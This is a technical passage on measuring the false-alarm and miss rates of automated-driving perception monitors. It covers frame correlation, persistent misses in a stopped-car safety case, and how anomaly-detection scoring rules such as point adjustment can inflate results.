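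simple rate = e^(−ρ²/2) ÷ Δt,

where ρ is the threshold and Δt the time between samples. Halving Δt doubles this estimate, although the noise has not changed. The match score varies smoothly, so one peak stays above the threshold for many samples, and Morrás and colleagues count each peak as a single false alarm.

To calculate the rate of peaks, they take the probability that at least one of two neighbouring samples is above the threshold and subtract the probability that a given sample is. What remains is the probability that the first sample is below and the second above, which is the onset rate per sample. As Δt shrinks, neighbouring samples become more alike and this probability shrinks in proportion. The number of alarms per second settles at

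C × ρ × e^(−ρ²/2),

where C depends on the range of frequencies in the template and the noise. The sampling interval has dropped out, and 1 ÷ (Cρ) takes its place as an effective interval between independent samples.

Morrás and colleagues checked the formula on 15 million simulated stretches of noise, each 512 seconds long. They measured the share P of stretches with at least one crossing and converted it to a rate with −ln(1 − P) ÷ T. The formula was accurate to within 0.1% for the three heaviest of the five pairs they tested. It overestimated the rate by less than 15% for the two lighter pairs.

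The result assumes that the score changes smoothly over time. A perception monitor's score may also contain noise that is independent in each frame, so every extra frame gives it another chance to cross the threshold briefly. If this flicker triggers the alarm in 0.1% of frames, it adds about 36 alarms per hour at 10 frames per second and 108 at 30. A developer can check for flicker by recounting the alarms in a log using only every second or third frame. A drop nearly proportional to the number of frames removed suggests flicker, while little change suggests errors that persist across frames.

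Scoring at a low frame rate misses many brief false alarms. nuScenes labels come twice a second, so a false alarm lasting a tenth of a second has a one-in-five chance of coinciding with a labelled frame. The measured share of time the alarm is on remains correct on average, but the count of alarms is too low.

### The extremal index

Many monitors compute a continuous score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Statisticians who study floods, heatwaves and market crashes face the same counting problem, and they describe it with the extremal index, θ. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, define it through the largest of N values. For a high threshold that a single value exceeds with probability p, the chance that none of the N values exceeds it is approximately

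(1 − p)^(Nθ).

The effective number of independent samples is therefore about N × θ. The index θ lies between 0 and 1, and 1 ÷ θ is the mean number of exceedances in a cluster. In an example from Buriticá and colleagues, each value is the largest of three consecutive noise readings. One extreme reading appears in three consecutive values, so exceedances typically come in threes and θ is 1/3. A monitor that reports the worst score from the last three frames would behave the same way.

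The simplest estimate of θ is the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances. For the hour with 12 alarms in 360 alarm frames, it is 12 ÷ 360, or 1/30. The analyst must choose how many quiet frames end a cluster, and *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (Auld and Papastathopoulos, 2019) notes that the estimate is sensitive to this choice. The paper also cites a result that distinct clusters become independent as the threshold rises, which supports using 1 − e^(−λT) for rare alarms.

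The correlation between neighbouring frames does not determine θ. Buriticá and colleagues compare two sequences in which each value is a fixed multiple φ of the previous value plus fresh noise. With normally distributed noise, θ is 1, so exceedances of very high thresholds occur singly, however strong the correlation. With heavy-tailed noise (a Student distribution with α degrees of freedom), θ for the absolute values is 1 − |φ|^α. For φ = 0.9 and α = 4, θ is about 0.34 and clusters average nearly three values, because one huge shock keeps the sequence above the threshold while the shock's effect decays.

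A burst length measured at a loose threshold may therefore be wrong for a strict one. Suppose a developer raises the threshold until p falls from 1% to 0.01%. If false alarms still last 3 seconds each, they fall from 12 per hour to 0.12 per hour. If they shorten to half a second, they fall only to 0.72 per hour, which is six times as many.

### Measuring the rate directly

Simulation or a long recording can replace the assumptions. Porter, Joshi and colleagues did this in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) for detectors of cyberattacks on machines. These detectors compare sensor readings with a model's predictions and raise an alarm when the differences, or residuals, look abnormal. Designers usually set the threshold as if successive residuals were independent. The paper shows with a short derivation that they are correlated even without an attack,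 because the model's error carries over from one step to the next. Earlier simulations had found a consistent gap between the expected and actual false-alarm rates.

Porter and colleagues therefore simulated a million attack-free steps for a range of thresholds, recorded the false-alarm rate for each, and interpolated to find the threshold for a desired rate. Their rates, from 1% to 30%, are still shares of time steps, so working out how often an operator gets interrupted also requires the burst length. Correlation changes the number of alarms per hour for any detector, but it changes the share of steps with an alarm only if the detector combines several residuals. Factories have a related problem with control charts, which flag unusual measurements on a production line. In *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2014) name frequent sampling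 as one cause of the correlation that distorts false-alarm rates.

Draft aviation tests score a whole hour at a time. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) describes a procedure in which each trial simulates an hour with a satellite fault. The receiver fails the trial if its position error exceeds the protection level undetected at any moment. These trials measure missed faults, but the same scoring would work for false alarms, with no need to convert from a per-sample rate. The simulated noise must still have a realistic or deliberately demanding correlation over time. The draft tests use a time constant of 4 seconds, which gives many effectively independent exposures per hour without letting the receiver average out the noise within the time to alert.

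Whole-hour scoring, which records only whether an hour contained a false alarm, is informative for a perception monitor only when false alarms are rare. Practically every hour contains at least one false alarm at either 12 or 50 per hour. Counting the false-alarm onsets in the log distinguishes the two rates.

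## From a per-frame miss rate to missed hazards

Persistence lowers false alarms per hour but raises the number of missed hazards, because consecutive missed frames are more likely to cover a whole hazard. A developer who assumes that frames are independent will therefore overestimate false alarms and, more dangerously, underestimate missed hazards.

Suppose that a monitor has a per-frame miss rate of 10% and that a hazard gives it 20 frames before the deadline, or two seconds at 10 frames per second. If the frames are independent, the alarm stays off throughout with probability 0.1^20, or 10^−20. In the two-state chain, the monitor misses the first frame with probability m, and another miss follows each miss with probability s. This gives

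chance of missing all N frames = m × s^(N − 1).

If s is 90%, the result is 0.1 × 0.9^19, or about 1.4%. In the table, the per-frame miss rate stays at 10% and only s changes.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Mean run of misses | Chance of missing all 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent frames) | 1.1 frames | 10^−20 |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.0000002 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 0.0014 |
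| 90% | 10 frames | 0.014 |
| 95% | 20 frames | 0.038 |
| 100% | the whole hazard | 0.1 |

If all hazards last the same number of frames, the chance that the monitor misses a hazard in every frame is at most the per-frame miss rate. The two are equal when the monitor misses every frame of some hazards and no frames of the others.

The independence formula also gives absurd results for faster cameras. At 20 frames per second, the same two seconds contain 40 frames, and the probability falls from 10^−20 to 10^−40. If misses last the same number of seconds as before, the chain gives 1.3%, almost unchanged.

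### Hazardous misperception patterns

Many missed objects make no difference to the car's safety. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored perception errors on two public driving datasets by their likely effect on the car's motion, such as the hardest braking a missed object would require. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error.

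In some situations, though, even a short gap in detection can lead to a collision. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead sometimes vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds (four frames at 10 frames per second). When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

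A miss rate therefore needs to be combined with a description of which misses cause harm, and in which situations. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calls this description a hazardous misperception pattern. It pairs a driving situation in which a wrong action leads to a crash with the sequences of perception errors that cause that action. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and its detector misses an oncoming car for so many frames that the driving software starts the turn.

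The chance of a crash from one pattern is the product of three probabilities:

chance of the situation × chance of the error sequence in that situation × chance of a crash given both.

Salay and colleagues calculate the middle term from the per-frame miss rate, because a test on single frames does not measure it. The formula they use, which they call a linking expression, includes the assumption about dependence.

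### The stopped-car safety case

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using the PointPillars lidar detector at 10 frames per second. The moving car should brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop 4 metres behind the other. From 40 km/h, it must start braking about 35 metres away and takes 5.5 seconds to stop, so the approach lasts at most 55 frames.

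If perception loses the stopped car, the driving software releases the brakes. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption that could cause a crash. In the worst case, the interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car and lasts 0.48 seconds, while the approaching car accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s². With these figures, the approaching car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s when the interruption begins and is back up to 9.4 m/s when it ends. That leaves about 15.5 metres, barely enough to stop with emergency braking at 2.86 m/s².

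At 10 frames per second, 0.48 seconds is 4.8 frames, which rounds up to 5. Adding the 9 consecutive misses before the tracker drops the car gives the 14 misses in the earlier tracker example.

Salay and colleagues count every approach with at least 14 misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered. This is cautious, because two separate runs of nine misses count as a crash even though the tracker would make them harmless.

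They measured the miss rate on KITTI, a public collection of daytime driving in and around Karlsruhe. In 1,479 frames with a car ahead and no crowd of other objects, the detector missed the car 5.2% of the time. A 99% margin for sampling error raised this to 6.7%. If each frame is an independent draw, the number of misses in 55 frames follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of at least 14 is

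Σ C(55, k) × 0.067^k × 0.933^(55 − k), summed from k = 14 to 55, = 1.15 × 10^−5,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. That is about one approach in 87,000. Using the measured 5.2% instead would give about one in 1.7 million, so the margin for sampling error alone makes the result roughly 19 times more cautious.

Crowded scenes, with more than 10 objects within 40 metres, have a much higher bound of 2.06 × 10^−3. The detector did slightly better in them, missing 4.5% of the cars. But the test had only 67 crowded frames, so allowing for sampling error raised the miss rate to 11%. After weighting by how common each kind of scene is, the bound for all approaches is about 1 in 10,000, and almost 90% of it comes from the crowded scenes.

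Salay and colleagues assume one stopped car every 500 metres. At a steady 40 km/h, their bound would then imply at most about one crash every 125 hours, provided that the frames are independent.

### Testing the bound against persistent misses

In the conclusion of *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues write that this independence assumption suits typical cars, but that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame too. They suggest a separate linking expression for such cars.

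They give a similar example earlier in the paper. Errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by a car's reflective surface are not, because the surface stays the same. Even the assumption about rain is doubtful, because in the sensor model of Berk and colleagues, a gust of rain affects measurements for several seconds.

If the detector misses one car in 1,000 throughout the approach, the chance of at least 14 misses is at least 0.001, which is 87 times the bound of 1.15 × 10^−5. The KITTI test could not have revealed this problem, because such cars add about 0.1 percentage points to the per-frame miss rate and the margin for sampling error was 1.5 points.

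Now suppose instead that every car is typical, but another miss follows each miss 90% of the time. The chance that the detector misses all of the first 14 frames is

0.067 × 0.9^13 ≈ 1.7%,

or nearly 1,500 times the bound. Allowing the run of misses to start at any later frame raises the chance to between 8% and 9%.

Both persistence values are illustrative. Salay and colleagues scored single frames, so their data do not show how often one miss follows another. But the bound fails well below 90% persistence. At about 51%, when the average run of misses lasts only two frames, the probability of a 14-miss run starting at the first frame already equals the bound by itself.

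We can infer very little about the chance of a crash from the per-frame miss rate without assuming how misses in different frames depend on each other. An average approach contains 55 × 0.067 = 3.7 misses. If misses always came in groups of exactly 14, then 3.7 ÷ 14, or 26%, of approaches would contain such a group. If they were spread evenly, none would. The chance of a crash could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 26% for the same per-frame rate.

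The two calculations also describe different kinds of persistence. In the chain, every run of misses eventually ends, so a longer approach helps, and the chance of missing all 55 frames is only about 0.02%. In the other calculation, misses persist because the car is unusual, and it stays unusual however long the approach lasts.

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) deals with this by giving each object a hidden "detectability", which the tracker estimates along with its position. If the detector has found an object consistently, the tracker treats a sudden miss as less likely. This helps only with objects that the detector has found at least once, because a car it has never found has no track from which to estimate anything.

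### When perception and the monitor fail together

So far, the calculation covers only the detector. If a monitor is watching it, a hazard goes unannounced only if perception fails and the monitor also stays silent until the deadline:

chance of an unannounced failure = chance that perception fails × chance that the monitor stays silent during that failure.

The monitor's overall miss rate on perception errors is not a safe substitute for the last term. Over 1,000 approaches of 55 frames each, a detector with a per-frame miss rate of 6.7% misses 3,685 frames. If 55 of those frames belong to one car that the detector misses throughout its approach, a monitor that flags every other miss but none of these 55 has a per-frame miss rate of only 1.5%. Multiplying 0.001 by 1.5% gives 15 unflagged whole-approach failures per million approaches, but the actual number is 1,000 per million because the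 monitor flags none of these failures.

Such a coincidence is plausible because the detector and its monitor often fail for the same reason. If both use the same camera, glare affects both for as long as it lasts. If the monitor reads the detector's internal activity, an object that barely registers in the network may not produce any unusual activity. And if the monitor looks for sudden changes, it misses an error that never changes.

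Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, found an early example of the last problem. Their monitor used a plausibility check, which compares an object's motion with its recent history, and a sensor check, which compares its position with lidar measurements. They took the true list of objects from a simulator, moved some of them, and recorded which errors each check caught.

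When position errors came and went at random, the plausibility check could catch more than 95% of those above 0.4 metres. It got worse as injected errors became more frequent, because neighbouring errors merged into lasting ones. It could not detect a permanent shift, since an object that is always a metre too far away still moves plausibly. The sensor check caught permanent shifts, and did so reliably from 0.7 metres with a lidar grid of half-metre cells.

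Speed errors showed a similar pattern. The plausibility check caught temporary errors above 2 metres per second but permanent ones only above 6, although Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of about 3 metres per second dangerous. The sensor check could not detect speed errors because it uses only positions.

The sensor check is a second source of evidence, but it caught only about 90% of position errors in the busier simulated scene, because other objects hid some of the shifted ones from the lidar. Buerkle and colleagues expect a higher detection rate in a real car, where perception would not report the hidden objects either. That higher rate would not make the car safer, since a hidden pedestrian would be missing from both the object list and the check.

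*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reuses the stopped-car case with a camera detector. Its monitor learns fuzzy rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day, brightness and blur to missed objects. The test scores each image separately and counts one missed car in the region ahead as hazardous, so it does not cover the 14-miss pattern.

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses (safety gain 0.0), which occurred in about one image in 200 (residual hazard 0.00495), and it unnecessarily rejected 3.2% of the images (availability cost 0.032). The paper attributes the low gain to the small amount of hazard left to remove. But a neural-network monitor in the same comparison had a safety gain of 0.0048, though it needlessly rejected 77% of the images. At least for stopped cars, the result therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the fuzzy monitor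 is an effective safeguard.

Testing on whole approaches would probably not improve this monitor's results much. Weather, brightness and time of day barely change in 5.5 seconds, so if the monitor accepts the first frame of an approach, it will probably accept most of the others. The extra frames therefore add few chances to detect the failure.

Crashes suggest that perception and monitoring can fail together on public roads. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras and has a "degradation detection system" that should warn the driver when visibility is too poor. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes with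 a missing or late alert in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These cases cannot show how often the monitor gives no alarm when perception fails, because NHTSA started from crashes, and a failure that triggered a timely alarm is much less likely to end in one. In July 2026, the investigation was still open, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more useful data, including how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and the distance driven with FSD on. The two time intervals would help show whether alerts come early enough.

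### What vehicle-level failure models assume

Models that estimate crash rates for a whole vehicle have to make some assumption about dependence. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use a simple product:

collision rate = rate of severe perception errors × share of time in a dangerous situation.

In the paper's test, PointPillars had three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recorded driving, lasting 17 frames in total. The paper treats each frame as a new situation, so it counts 17 errors, or 12.1 per hour. (It prints the rate as "per second", but its figures give a rate per hour.) In highway recordings, about 20% of the time was spent in a dangerous situation. The model then predicts a collision roughly every 0.4 hours. The paper describes the detector as an academic example rather than a production system.

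Counting the three misses as single events gives 2.1 errors per hour and a collision every 2.3 hours. Counting frames makes this detector look almost six times worse. In the stopped-car case, treating frames as separate makes the system look safer, because a crash requires many misses in a row. The direction of the error depends on whether the model counts each missed frame as a possible crash or requires a sequence of them.

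Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of 5 frames produce the same error rate in their model, even though the two differ significantly in practice. They leave the duration of errors to future work.

The product also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Suppose that dangerous situations take up 20% of all driving time but 40% of driving time in fog. If every severe error happens in fog, the true collision rate is twice what the model predicts. Splitting the data by speed and driving conditions, as Oboril and colleagues' model allows, can reduce this error. Splitting does not help when the miss itself creates the danger, as when a miss begins at a safe distance and lasts until the car is too close to stop.

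In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate bounds on the chance that an emergency-braking system stops in time for a stationary obstacle. In their synthetic test, the chance of detection rises from 18% at 50 metres to 92% at 10 metres. At each step, the model makes a new random draw that does not depend on earlier misses.

Their method estimates a range for the detection probability at each distance, and they prove that the resulting safety estimate is conservative with high probability. The guarantee accounts for limited data and for changes in detection within a distance band. The ranges can allow for small differences between obstacles, but if the detector misses an obstacle at every distance, that obstacle's detection probability would be far outside them, and the calculated safety probability could be much too high.

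*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* models the driving policy's failure rate as dependent on whether perception detects the hazard in time, detects it late or misses it, which the simple product leaves out. In some of the paper's experiments, the policy fails 100 to 1,000 times more often after a perception failure than after a timely detection. The paper finds that this has little effect on overall safety, because perception failures are rare.

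That finding depends on the chance that perception misses a hazard entirely. The table applies the accident formula given earlier to the stopped-car figures, with the same policy failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in a million. The results are only illustrative because the two papers study different situations.

| Assumption about misses | Chance of a perception failure per hazard | Accidents per million hazards |
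|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 0.00115% | 1.0 |
| One car in 1,000 missed throughout | 0.1% | 2 |
| 90% persistence, first 14 frames missed | 1.7% | 18 |

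## Grouping frames into episodes and matching alarms to hazards

In the recordings used by Oboril and colleagues, the model counted three long misses as 17 errors because it counted by frame. Counting by episode avoids this, but the analyst then has to decide where each episode begins and ends, and which alarm belongs to which hazard. These decisions can change the results as much as a better monitor would.

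Most published scoring rules come from time-series anomaly detection, the search for unusual stretches in data from servers, factories and spacecraft. An anomaly in that field corresponds to a hazard episode here.

### From scores to a list of alarms

Many monitors produce a score for each frame. An analyst can turn the scores into counts in five steps:

1. Threshold the score, so that the alarm is on in every frame above the threshold.
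2. Merge alarms separated by a gap shorter than g frames.
3. Drop alarms shorter than m frames.
4. Match each remaining alarm to the hazards it overlaps, with a stated tolerance before and after each hazard.
5. Settle the cases where one alarm overlaps two hazards or several alarms overlap one.

The analyst should fix the threshold before the test. Many researchers try every threshold on the test data and report the best result. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes that result as an upper limit that assumes perfect tuning. Nobody can tune a car's monitor this way, because there are no labels for future drives.

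The choice of g and m can change the false-alarm count more than tenfold. Suppose that an hour at 10 frames per second contains no hazard, and that the raw alarm comes on 38 times:

- 20 bursts of 4 frames, in two patches of glare with 10 bursts each and 3-frame gaps between them
- 15 isolated flashes of 1 frame
- 3 solid alarms of 40 frames

The table gives the number of false alarms in that hour under different rules.

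| | Keep all alarms | Drop alarms under 3 frames | Drop alarms under 5 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 38 | 23 | 3 |
| Merge gaps under 5 frames | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Merging usually lowers the count, but in the last column it raises it from 3 to 5, because each patch of glare becomes one alarm of 67 frames, which is too long to drop. Dropping alarms under 5 frames before merging would give a count of 3, so the order of the steps matters.

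The vehicle's response to alarms is a sensible guide for choosing both values. If a car needs two seconds to get back to speed after an alarm, two alarms one second apart cause a single interruption, so g should be about two seconds. Dropping short alarms is fair only if the vehicle doesn't respond to them. A car that brakes on the first alarm frame will brake for a one-frame alarm.

SzCORE, the seizure-scoring standard, merges events less than 90 seconds apart and splits events longer than five minutes. Splitting prevents an alarm that never clears from counting as only one false alarm. The same rules would work for a car, but with much shorter times.

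### Matching alarms to hazards

A tolerance around each labelled hazard allows for imprecise labels. Yang and colleagues note that annotators often disagree about when an anomaly starts and ends, so an alarm just before the labelled start may be correct. But a wide tolerance also lets more chance alarms match. If a 3-second hazard occurs once a minute, a brief random alarm has a 5% chance of coinciding with it. With a tolerance of 10 seconds on each side, the chance rises to 38%, and the false-alarm count falls by about a third even though the monitor is no better.

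A hazard whose alarm comes after the deadline counts as missed, but the alarm is not false, because the hazard was real. Reporting late alarms separately avoids penalising the monitor twice and shows how many misses a faster monitor could prevent.

When one long alarm overlaps two hazards, the usual rule credits the monitor with detecting both. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* that it would also be reasonable to credit only the first, because the monitor raised only one alarm. For a vehicle, the better choice depends on how the car or its operator responds to the alarm. A car that stays stopped while the alarm is on is protected from the second hazard, but an operator who has already dismissed the alarm may not notice that a second hazard has begun.

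When several alarms overlap one hazard, the monitor has detected one hazard, and the extra alarms are redundant. Wagner and colleagues treat redundant alarms as a drawback because an operator cannot tell whether a new alarm refers to the same problem. These alarms are not false alarms under the definition used here, so they need a separate count.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose a monitor raises ten alarms during one hazard and one false alarm elsewhere. Counting alarms gives a precision of 10/11. Yang and colleagues count detected hazards instead of correct alarms, which gives 1/2.

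### A 30-frame example

In this short recording, H marks a hazard frame and A an alarm frame.

```
frame    1       10        20        30
hazard   .....HHHHHHHH.......HH........
alarm    .A........AAAAA...........AA..
```

The hazards are at frames 6–13 and 21–22, and the alarms are at frames 2, 11–15 and 27–28. Recall is the share of hazards (or hazard frames) that the monitor catches, which is one minus the miss rate. Papers often combine recall and precision into one number:

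F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision).

In the frame-by-frame count, 10 frames have a hazard, 8 have an alarm, and 3 have both. Recall is 3/10, or 0.30, and precision is 3/8, or 0.375.

The **segment-wise** rule counts whole episodes, and any overlap between an alarm and a hazard is a match. The monitor detects one of two hazards, so recall is 0.5. One of three alarms matches a hazard, so precision is 1/3. A composite score combines this episode recall with frame-by-frame precision.

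In **point adjustment**, the analyst marks every frame of a hazard as caught if the alarm is on in at least one of them, then counts frames as usual. All 8 frames of the first hazard become hits, so recall is 8/10, or 0.8, and precision is 8 ÷ (8 + 5), or 0.62.

**Point adjustment with a delay limit.** The analyst makes the adjustment only if the alarm is on in one of the hazard's first k frames, and otherwise treats the whole hazard as missed. With k = 3, the alarm would have to come on by frame 8, but it comes on at frame 11, so recall is 0.

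**Range-based.** Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, score each hazard from 0 to 1 and average the results:

hazard score = α × existence + (1 − α) × cardinality × overlap.

Existence is 1 if any alarm touches the hazard. Overlap is the share of the hazard that alarms cover, and the analyst can weight early, middle or late frames more heavily. Cardinality is 1 if a single alarm covers the hazard and a smaller value, such as 1/x, if x alarms do. Precision scores each alarm the same way, but without the existence term. With α = 0, equal weights and no cardinality penalty, the hazards score 3/8 and 0, and the alarms score 0, 3/5 and 0. Recall is the mean hazard score, 0.19, and precision is the mean alarm score, 0.20.

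The last column of the table shows the F1 of an alarm that stays on for all 30 frames.

| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 of an always-on alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Segment-wise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Composite | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Point-adjusted | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Point-adjusted, 3-frame limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
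| Range-based | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Segment-wise scoring gives the always-on alarm an F1 of 1 because its single alarm overlaps every hazard. The other rules give it 0.50 only because hazards fill a third of this recording. If hazards filled 1% of the frames, its frame-by-frame F1 would fall to 0.02, but its segment-wise F1 would still be 1.

Merging can have the same effect. The gaps between the three alarms last 8 and 11 frames. If the analyst merges alarms less than 12 frames apart, the three become one alarm from frame 2 to frame 28, and segment-wise recall and precision both rise to 1. Merging alarms less than 9 frames apart joins the false alarm at frame 2 to the late alarm at frame 11, so the monitor seems to have been on when the first hazard began. It is safer to use merged alarms only for counting interruptions, and to use the signal the vehicle received to judge whether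 an alarm came in time.

### Point adjustment and random detectors

The argument for point adjustment is that one alert may be enough to make an engineer investigate. But the adjustment can greatly raise scores, as in an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), where F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.85.

*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) derives precision and recall under point adjustment and shows how random scores can get good results. Suppose that a detector turns its alarm on at random in 2% of frames. By the earlier formula for independent frames, it has an 87% chance of hitting a 100-frame hazard at least once, which is also the adjusted recall if all hazards have this length. If hazards fill 5% of the frames, adjusted precision is

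0.05 × 0.87 ÷ (0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70,

and F1 is 0.77. Without the adjustment, F1 would be 0.03. At 10 frames per second, this detector would raise about 670 false alarms per hour. A higher frame rate would improve its adjusted recall further, because each hazard would contain more frames to hit.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores can match the best published detectors under point adjustment. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *No Scale Left Behind*, cite this result as random scores reaching an adjusted F1 above 0.70 on most standard datasets. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), the random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most datasets and the lowest F1 without adjustment. Kim and colleagues also found that, even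 without adjustment, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods, so the scoring rule was not the only problem.

Yang and colleagues compared many scores on synthetic data and three public collections, using four real detectors and three kinds of random detector. The random detectors raised alarms on about as many frames as were anomalous.

| F1-type score | Real detectors | Random detectors |
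|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Segment-wise | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Composite | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Point-adjusted | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Point-adjusted, K% rule | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Point-adjusted, delay limit | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Range-based | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Affiliation | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Point adjustment and affiliation give real detectors their highest scores, but they also give random detectors by far their highest scores. With the best threshold, the random detectors would score even higher under point adjustment. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reports an adjusted F1 of 0.89 for random noise at its best threshold on synthetic data.

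The K% rule applies point adjustment to a hazard only if alarms cover at least K% of its frames. As *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) explains, K = 0 is ordinary point adjustment, while K = 100 gives no adjustment if the detector misses even one frame. Some papers therefore report the area under the curve obtained by varying K over its full range.

Papers also differ on how to treat hits when an alarm's coverage of a hazard is below the limit. In the 30-frame example, the alarm covers 37.5% of the first hazard, which is below the limit when K = 50. The usual rule keeps the three hits, so recall is 0.30, while Yang and colleagues delete them, which reduces recall to 0.

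The K% rule poorly suits a monitor that has to trigger a safe response. An alarm that stops the car at the start of a hazard and then clears may cover only a tenth of the hazard, while an alarm that covers the last half may come too late. The delay limit, with k set by the deadline, is closer to what a vehicle needs. But the version above still counts frames after the adjustment, so a 10-second hazard counts ten times as much as a 1-second hazard. Counting each hazard once gives the episode miss rate.

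In *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), Sørbø and Ruocco recommend the composite score when a warning at any time during an anomaly is enough. They also describe a version of point adjustment that fills in only the frames after the first hit, so a late alarm still lowers recall. In the example, recall would stay at 0.30 because the alarm is already on from frame 11 to the end of the hazard.

Some recent papers still report point-adjusted scores, often alongside others. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports adjusted F1, unadjusted F1 and the area under the K% curve. Guo and colleagues mainly use VUS-PR, which averages precision and recall over all thresholds and a range of small timing tolerances. VUS-PR is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it does not measure a monitor's errors at one threshold.

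Lyu tested on 250 recordings whether the replacements for point adjustment also reward random detectors. A random detector succeeded on a recording if it scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. The table shows the share of recordings on which it succeeded.

| Score | One random attempt | Best of 41 random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% |
| Point-adjusted F1, K = 50 | 2% | 14% |
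| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 6% |

With a single attempt, all of these scores are fairly reliable. But picking the best of three attempts made affiliation F1 fail on a quarter of the recordings. Range-based F1 was less reliable on one of Lyu's other datasets, where the best of 41 attempts succeeded on 35% of the recordings. A team that trains a monitor several times and publishes only the best run raises its score in the same way, so the report should include the number of attempts.

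### Scores for near misses

Affiliation scores measure how close alarms are to hazards, even when the two do not overlap. They divide the recording into one zone per hazard, with boundaries halfway between neighbouring hazards. The precision of an alarm frame is the chance that a random frame in the zone would be at least as far from the hazard. Recall is based on the distance from each hazard frame to the nearest alarm.

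In the example, the second hazard's zone runs from about frame 18 to frame 30. The alarm at frame 27 comes 5 frames, or half a second, after the hazard ends. Of the 13 frames in the zone, 4 are at least that far from the hazard, so the alarm still gets a precision of 4/13, or 0.31.

This calculation also explains why random alarms score so well. A random frame is on average about as close to the hazard as other random frames, so its precision is around one half. With many random alarms, one is always near the hazard, so recall is close to 1. F1 is then about two-thirds, which agrees with Lyu's median of 0.68 for a single random attempt.

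Lyu also tested how far an alarm can be from an anomaly and still score well. Affiliation F1 stayed within about 2% of the best real detector's score even when the alarm was off by four times the typical anomaly length. For a 3-second hazard, that would be an error of 12 seconds.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *DQE*, propose a score that treats hits, near misses and false alarms separately. Around each hazard, they mark out a near-miss zone, and everything beyond it, up to the halfway point to the next hazard, is the false-alarm zone. The score at one threshold is

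√( (capture + near miss) ÷ 2 × false-alarm score ).

Capture is 1 if any alarm overlaps the hazard and 0 otherwise. The near-miss score is the product of three factors: one falls as the nearest alarm gets further away, one as the average distance grows, and one as alarms fill more of the near-miss zone. The false-alarm score falls as alarms fill more of the outer zone. Li and colleagues average the result over all thresholds and then over all hazards.

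DQE fixes a weakness of frame counting, which gives long anomalies more weight than short ones. In one example from the DQE paper, one detector covers a single long anomaly and misses four others, while a second detector briefly hits all five. The first detector has the higher frame-by-frame F1 (0.33 versus 0.05), but the second has the higher DQE (1.00 versus 0.20).

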